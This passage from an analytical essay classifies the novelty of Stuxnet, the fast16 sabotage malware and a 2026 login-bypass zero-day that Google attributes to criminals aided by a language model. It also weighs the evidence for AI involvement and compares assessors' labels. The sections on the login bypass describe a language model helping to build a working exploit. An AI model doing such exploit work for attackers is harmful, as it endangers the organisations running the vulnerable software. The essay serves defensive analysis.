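Langner thinks a small group of industrial-control specialists could have written the early version, and organisations with a stock of Windows zero-days joined later. The attackers also needed detailed intelligence about the plant. He concludes that they must have tested the attack on a working set of centrifuges with real uranium gas, because empty machines would have reacted differently. The answers to the four questions are that nobody had defined the search space, a realistic test was extremely expensive, the attack combined knowledge from several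 fields, and its success depended partly on engineers blaming their own equipment.

So Stuxnet did not need one person who understood everything, though somebody had to see how to combine the specialists' knowledge. Even that step had a precedent in the earlier sabotage, which Langner says Stuxnet converted from analogue to digital. This supports Drexler's view that broad ability can belong to a collection of specialists. But it doesn't show that a collection of narrow *tools* could have invented Stuxnet, because every specialist on the team had a person's general intelligence.

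Repeating an attack can take far fewer resources than inventing it. Langner argues that later attackers without a government's resources could learn the general method and use it against more ordinary plants, many of which have similar equipment. He thinks people could eventually turn the method into an algorithm. If so, a narrow system might one day search for attacks of this kind, although the first one required people from several professions.

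### How a later discovery changes a "first"

In April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, sabotage malware from 2005. It altered the results of high-precision calculations, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that its makers aimed to produce the same wrong answers throughout a facility. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) writes that it is almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet.

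According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, the researchers call fast16 the first operation of its kind and place it at least five years before Stuxnet. The five years appear to be counted to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. The earliest known Stuxnet sample is from 2007, about two years after fast16.

The discovery weakens any claim that Stuxnet was the first digital sabotage, but it doesn't change the profile above. The plant's catalogue in 2007 could not have included malware that nobody publicly described until 2026. If Iran had found fast16 at the time, "software that quietly falsifies results" might belong in the catalogue. Even then, a plan to double-check calculations would not have protected the controllers, so the Stuxnet mechanism would probably still need its own entry.

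A second assessor could disagree more seriously about the controllers, describing the method as an ordinary rootkit and the controllers as a new target instead of recording a new mechanism. As with the disagreement over prompt injection, it helps to compare the planned responses. "New target" is right if the plant already had a way to check for hidden code and had merely failed to apply it to the controllers, but "new mechanism" describes the problem better if the check could not run on a controller at all.

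### The login bypass of May 2026

On May 11, 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone, in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the attacker still needed a valid username and password. The developer had written a fixed exception (a hard-coded trust assumption) into the program, which contradicted the rule that every user must supply the second factor.

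Google hasn't named the tool, so the catalogue here is a general one, held by an organisation that used the tool before the developers learned of the flaw. The flaw was new to the catalogue, but its type was already known. Programmers have long known that login checks can contain unsafe exceptions, and CWE has several entries for ways to bypass authentication.

The attack needed both a stolen password and the flaw, but that alone doesn't make it a new combination. Organisations tolerate some stolen passwords because they rely on the second factor, but nobody responsible for the tool knew about the flaw, so they weren't tolerating it. Fixing the flaw restores the protection. Administration tools are also familiar targets, since whoever controls one may control many other machines.

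The criminals planned to exploit the flaw on a large scale, but the profile can record only the plan. Google says that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with it. Even a successful campaign would not necessarily have been new in scale. Google's Hultquist says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals often use zero-days in fast, widespread attacks, because they can't keep a flaw quiet for long while extorting victims. To judge whether the scale was new, an assessor would also need to know how many break-ins a particular organisation could handle.

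### Google's evidence and its inference

Google's published evidence comes from the exploit's code, which contained many tutorial-style explanatory notes, detailed help menus, unusually tidy formatting, and a severity score that appeared to be made up. (Security researchers rate flaws on a standard scale from 0 to 10.) Google says these features are typical of language models, and infers from them with "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help find the flaw and turn it into an exploit.

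The evidence supports the second half of that inference much better than the first. Suppose there are two explanations. In one, a model found the flaw and wrote the script. In the other, a person found the flaw and asked a model to write the script. The odds between them after seeing the script are

odds after = odds before × P(script | model found the flaw) / P(script | person found the flaw).

A model writes the script in both cases, so the two probabilities should be about the same and the fraction close to 1. Somebody who considered the explanations equally likely before should still think so. The invented severity score may slightly favour the first explanation, since a model might add one when reporting a flaw it had found, but it might equally add one when asked to write a professional-looking exploit. Google may have other, unpublished evidence.

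It also gives a general reason to think that a model could have found the flaw. Fuzzers look for crashes, and static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, often look for dangerous operations on untrusted input. The faulty login neither crashed nor performed such an operation. A language model can compare what a developer seems to have intended with an exception that defeats that intention. An AI could therefore plausibly have found the flaw, but people also find logic flaws by reading code. Google adds that the best models still struggle with complicated authorisation rules in large organisations.

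Some press coverage was more confident than Google, which said only that it believed the exploit was the first of its kind. SiliconANGLE called it the first "confirmed" case. In Engadget's *Google announces its first-ever discovery of a zero-day exploit made with AI*, Hultquist describes the case as "the tip of the iceberg". The remark is a prediction about other attacks and adds no evidence about this one. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the types of flaws people discover. This partly supports the prediction, but a trend can't show who found a particular flaw.

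### Whether a narrow tool could have found it

The four questions suggest that a narrow search might have been enough. The tool's code was public, anyone could check a bypass by trying to log in, the knowledge belonged to one field, and nobody had to predict people's reactions. As with other logic flaws, the searcher has to know what counts as wrong, but for two-factor authentication somebody can write the rule in one line. For every user *u*,

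access(*u*) implies password(*u*) and second factor(*u*).

A tool could then search for any route to access that breaks the rule. It would also find legitimate exceptions, such as devices a user has asked the program to remember, and somebody would have to list those. This is much easier than describing everything that could go wrong with a program's logic. Existing scanners handle this type of flaw poorly, but that isn't a reason to think only a general model could find it.

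Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a related case in which other attackers tried giving an AI programming tool a collection of more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities to help it find logic flaws it might otherwise miss. If this works, a catalogue of old mistakes may help find new instances of them even when the search relies on a general model.

There is no confirmed use of the exploit against a victim, so there is little evidence of what the running defences could measure. Google found the exploit while investigating the criminals, not by scanning the tool. Keeping the tool off the public internet would have blocked an outsider with a stolen password, even if nobody had discovered the flaw, but it would not have blocked someone already inside the network.

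A second assessor could record new scale because of the planned campaign, especially if the purpose were to warn other organisations. It would be clearer to write "planned, not observed". The use of AI doesn't belong in any of the record's four fields, since the flaw would work the same way whoever found it.

### Comparing the profiles

| | September 11 attacks | Stuxnet | Login bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
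| Catalogue and date | The FAA's, September 10, 2001 | Natanz security staff's in 2007, reconstructed | An organisation using the tool, before its developers knew of the flaw |
| Mechanism | Known | New in the controllers | New flaw of a known type |
| Combination | New to the defences, though analysts had considered it | New, across several fields | Not new |
| Target | Known | Known | Known |
| Scale | Not new by the strict test | Not new | Planned, not observed |
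| What the defences missed | The hijackers' purpose | Altered controllers | An exception in the login code |
| Protection that needn't recognise the attack | Hardened cockpit doors | Gauges independent of the controllers | Keeping the tool off the public internet |
| What the invention required | Ordinary human judgement about crews | Several specialists and somebody to join their knowledge | Comparing the code with its purpose, perhaps by a simple rule |
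| Likely disagreement | Whether the FAA's paper counts as an entry | New mechanism or new target | Whether a planned scale counts |

These disagreements can change many of the answers. Each assessor gives twelve yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of novelty in each attack. The first assessor, judging the login bypass by its type of flaw, answers yes for the September 11 combination and for Stuxnet's mechanism and combination. If the second assessor makes every alternative choice described above, they answer yes for the scale of the September 11 attacks, for Stuxnet's combination and target, and for the scale of the login bypass. The two then agree on seven of the twelve answers, or 58%.

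Some agreement would happen by chance, since both usually answer no. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, allows for this. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Here *E* is (3/12 × 4/12) + (9/12 × 8/12), which is also 7/12, so κ is 0. Two careful people who know the same facts could therefore agree no more often than by chance. This is close to a worst case, because the second assessor took the other side of every disputed answer. Twelve answers are also too few to estimate how often real assessors disagree. But most of the disagreement disappears once both assessors state which catalogue they used, what counts as an entry and whether they include plans, so assessors should compare those choices before they compare labels.

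### Errors in classifying the three attacks

Giving an attack only one label can lead defenders to fix the wrong thing. Much of the early news coverage of Stuxnet focused on one Windows zero-day, and people soon described the worm as a tool for stealing industrial designs. Its purpose was sabotage, but Symantec recalls that the early reports were hard to dispel. A manager who recorded only "zero-day" might install patches faster and leave the controllers unchanged. Langner complains that many recommendations made after the attack, including patches, antivirus software and isolation from the internet, reflected this kind of misunderstanding.

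Surprise is also a poor sign of novelty, because it depends on who heard the warning. The acting director of the FBI didn't learn until September 11 that his agents had arrested a man who was taking flying lessons, while the director of the CIA had known for weeks. The arrest would have surprised only the FBI director, although both men faced the same attack. An assessor should therefore check what the catalogue's owner had recorded. If an official was surprised, the assessor should also check whether information reached the right people.

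People also mistake technical sophistication for novelty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sophisticated Stuxnet Malware is Approaching 18 Months Old* repeats Symantec's conclusion that Stuxnet was the first malware to exploit four zero-days. But using four flaws instead of one doesn't by itself make a new mechanism or combination. The version of Stuxnet with those zero-days had a simpler attack on the centrifuges than the version before it. The September 11 hijackers used no new technology, yet their combination defeated the plans that airlines had made for hijackings.
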